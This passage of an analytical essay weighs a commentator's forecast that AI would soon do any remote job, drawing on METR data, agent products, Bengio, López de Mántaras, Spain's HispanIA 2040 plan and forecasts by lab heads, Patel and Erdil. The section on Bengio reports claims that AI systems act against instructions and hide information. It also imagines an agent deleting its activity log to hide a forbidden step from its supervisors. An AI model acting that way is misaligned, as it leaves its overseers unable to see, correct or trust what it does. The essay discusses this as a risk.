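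But AI's skill at software could matter for other jobs too, if it shortens the wait for better models of every kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* supports this. METR used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At twice the pace, a 64-fold rise takes one year instead of two. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

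But the finding covers "well-specified" tasks, to which the objection doesn't apply. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The assessment makes an early date for AGI more likely, but it doesn't measure how well AI copes with a job that nobody has specified.

### The products that surprised him

Hernández's own evidence that AI is advancing quickly comes from the tools he has used. He told Morales that a second leap, after the arrival of agents in December 2025, came in mid-2026 with Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work. Between the two, he built his own agents with a program called OpenClaw and stopped using ChatGPT and Claude, returning only after their makers added similar abilities.

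OpenClaw is free software that lets a language model act on the user's own computer and accounts. According to Wurzinger's *The AI That Executes* (2026), the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger built it as a weekend project at the end of 2025, and by late January it drew about two million visitors in one week. It was risky to run. Harvard D3's *Future Proof with AI* compares installing it in a business to giving a stranger the keys to the office.

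The two commercial products offer something similar to people who don't program. Anthropic extended Cowork to phones and the web on 7 July 2026. According to Miranda's *La mejor función de Claude ya está disponible en iPhone y Android* (2026), tasks continue in the background while the user makes the final decisions. OpenAI presented ChatGPT Work two days later. La República's *OpenAI presenta ChatGPT Work Agent para realizar tareas durante horas* (2026) describes an agent that can work for hours on documents, spreadsheets, presentations and web applications.

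The change was less abrupt than Hernández makes it sound. OpenAI added plug-ins to ChatGPT in March 2023 and released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025. Cowork was already on sale by March 2026, when Anthropic let users direct it from a phone, so the mid-year leap came partly from more people being able to use it in more places.

Steady progress can also feel like a leap to one person. Suppose the tasks he cares about take an expert three hours. An agent with a one-hour horizon will usually fail at them, and he will dismiss it. Three doublings later, it has an eight-hour horizon and usually succeeds. At one doubling every four months, that takes a year, but he may notice only the month in which the agent became useful. His surprise would then reflect the same progress that METR measures, so it wouldn't be an independent reason to expect AGI soon.

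His experience shows that agents can do some real work for a person who knows how to set them up. He also acted on his opinion by dropping two products he knew well. But his experience doesn't show how often the agents failed or how they would do on work he didn't choose. He cites no benchmark, which would have let others compare models from before and after December 2025 on the same tasks.

People are also poor judges of how AI affects their own work. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools they used are long out of date, so the trial is weak evidence about today's agents, but the programmers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant. METR (2026) later cited the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers as one reason to discount a staff survey that Anthropic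 had used in a risk report.

Hernández is also an unusual user. *Agentes IA OpenAI* (Blanco, 2026), an article on a web-hosting company's blog, cites June 2026 figures showing that about 98% of OpenAI's employees used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, compared with 17% of business accounts and under 1% of individual accounts. Insiders may recognise earlier what agents can do, or the gap may exist because OpenAI employs many programmers with easy access to its products. In either case, Hernández had been building agents for months when hardly any individual customers used one, so his experience is a better guide to what agents can do for keen users than to what they do for most people.

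### Scientists' warnings and Yoshua Bengio

Hernández told Hadad that "we are creating a technology that we don't understand". His channel began covering scientists' warnings in 2023, the year of two well-known appeals. In March, an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Mis derechos, mi futuro*, Fundación Cotec's source notes for a video, lists Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. In May, hundreds of executives and researchers signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Roose, 2023, *Los líderes del sector advierten sobre el 'riesgo de extinción'*). Neither the letter nor the statement gives a date for AGI.

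Bengio, a Canadian who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, gave Hernández an interview on 8 May 2026. Sur's *La inteligencia que inquieta*, an opinion essay written with the help of AI, says that Bengio spoke of evidence that AI systems already act against instructions and hide information, and that he compared training advanced AI to raising a tiger cub. He has made the same comparison on a World Economic Forum podcast, where he said that AIs have "goals that we did not put in". The essay reports no forecast of when AGI will arrive.

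Evidence of this kind is about risk. If an agent deletes part of its activity log so that its supervisors won't notice a forbidden step, its developers have failed to control it, which is alarming however capable it is. The agent does need some ability to work out what its supervisors will look at. But nobody could tell from this whether AI will be able to run a company's accounts in one year or in fifteen, and a perfectly obedient AI could reach human level next year.

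Bengio also discussed timing in a February interview. According to The Singju Post's (2026) introduction to the transcript, he explains why growth curves point to human-level planning much sooner than many expect. That is evidence for an early date, and it is the exponential argument again. In May, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his warning that this could happen within ten years. That warning requires only that such machines might exist by 2036, which is a much weaker claim than that they probably will.

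He has also questioned whether AGI is the right thing to wait for. In Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he suggests no longer treating it as the next big milestone if AI's intelligence stays "jagged", meaning superb at some tasks and weak at others. A jagged AI could be dangerous long before it could do every job. This view is awkward for Hernández because his forecast covered "any" remote job, and it would be wrong if AI's weak spots kept it from doing some of them.

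### Ramón López de Mántaras and the Spanish government

Hernández also invites people who aren't alarmed by AI's progress. On 3 April 2025 his guest was Ramón López de Mántaras, who founded the AI research institute of CSIC, Spain's national research council. According to Fundación Cotec's summary, López de Mántaras holds that AI is software and that "intelligence" is the wrong word for what it does. He prefers the term "advanced information processors".

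This is mostly a dispute about words. If an advanced information processor can prepare a company's tax return as well as an accountant, the accountant's job is at risk whatever anyone calls the software. But in the abstract for a January 2026 talk, López de Mántaras also argues that understanding the world depends on interacting with it through a body (Societat Catalana de Física, 2026). If he is right, AI without a body should keep failing at work that takes ordinary physical sense, such as noticing that a delivery plan has a driver unloading a piano alone. Remote workers use that sense even though they do their jobs on a screen. Steady success at such everyday planning would count heavily against his argument, though success at mathematics wouldn't refute it.

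The Spanish government has gone further and doubted the date itself. In the prologue to the Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia's *HispanIA 2040* (2025), Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez writes that AGI probably won't exist this century. He considers the delay good news because it leaves time to debate and legislate. The introduction adds that most experts agree that an all-powerful AI, able to replace and control people, won't exist this century either.

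The claim about experts is hard to reconcile with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which gave 2047 as the even-odds date. An "all-powerful" AI may be more capable than the AI described in the survey, but Sánchez gives the same century for AGI. He also writes that "something" will not become "someone", but this concerns consciousness and personhood, which AGI does not require under OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's definitions.

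*HispanIA 2040* is more a plan for using AI than a study of where AI is going. It works from the technology as it stood and concedes that, within a few years, AI might gain abilities that nobody was yet considering. It lists producing original scientific knowledge among the uncertain abilities, and AI has since proved major open conjectures in mathematics. The government also has a stake because it wants Spaniards to adopt AI without fear. The prologue is good evidence of official opinion in 2025, but it does little to show that AGI won't arrive early.

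### What the heads of AI companies say

There is no record of Hernández quoting a laboratory head's date for AGI, although his forecast about disease closely resembles one by Hassabis. DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025) reported that in April 2025 Hassabis expected human-level AI in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away; 3,000 days would end in December 2032. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote the following month that what he calls powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or take much longer. In April 2024, Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrongly predicted that AI would be smarter than people the next year.

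Unlike outsiders, these men see models before release and know how much computing power their companies have ordered. This helps them forecast the next year or so much more than it helps them forecast 2035. They also raise money from investors who have to believe that AI will soon be worth far more than it earns now, so predicting early dates helps them. Their financial interest doesn't prove them wrong, and it can't explain why Hassabis's range was so much later than Musk's date. But it makes agreement among them weaker evidence than agreement among people with no financial stake.

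### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

In late 2026, forecasts by informed people outside the big laboratories still differed by a decade. Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster who interviews AI researchers at length, had thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

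Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, so people with a commercial interest in AI don't always predict early dates.

Part of the gap between 2030 and 2040 exists because the dates answer different questions. Matching the best experts depends on ability, while full automation plausibly also requires robots and companies that use them. On a question closer to Patel's, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029.

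They also seem to differ on how much mathematics reveals about other work. Mathematical answers can be checked immediately, as Hassabis pointed out at Davos, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from every failure, whereas a manager may wait a year to find out whether hiring someone was a mistake. Patel's date is plausible if AI learns to do without quick feedback, or if AI researchers' own work can be checked well enough for AI to take it over. Otherwise, Erdil's date is plausible. Hernández's forecast that AI would be able to do any remote job in 2026 was earlier than either.
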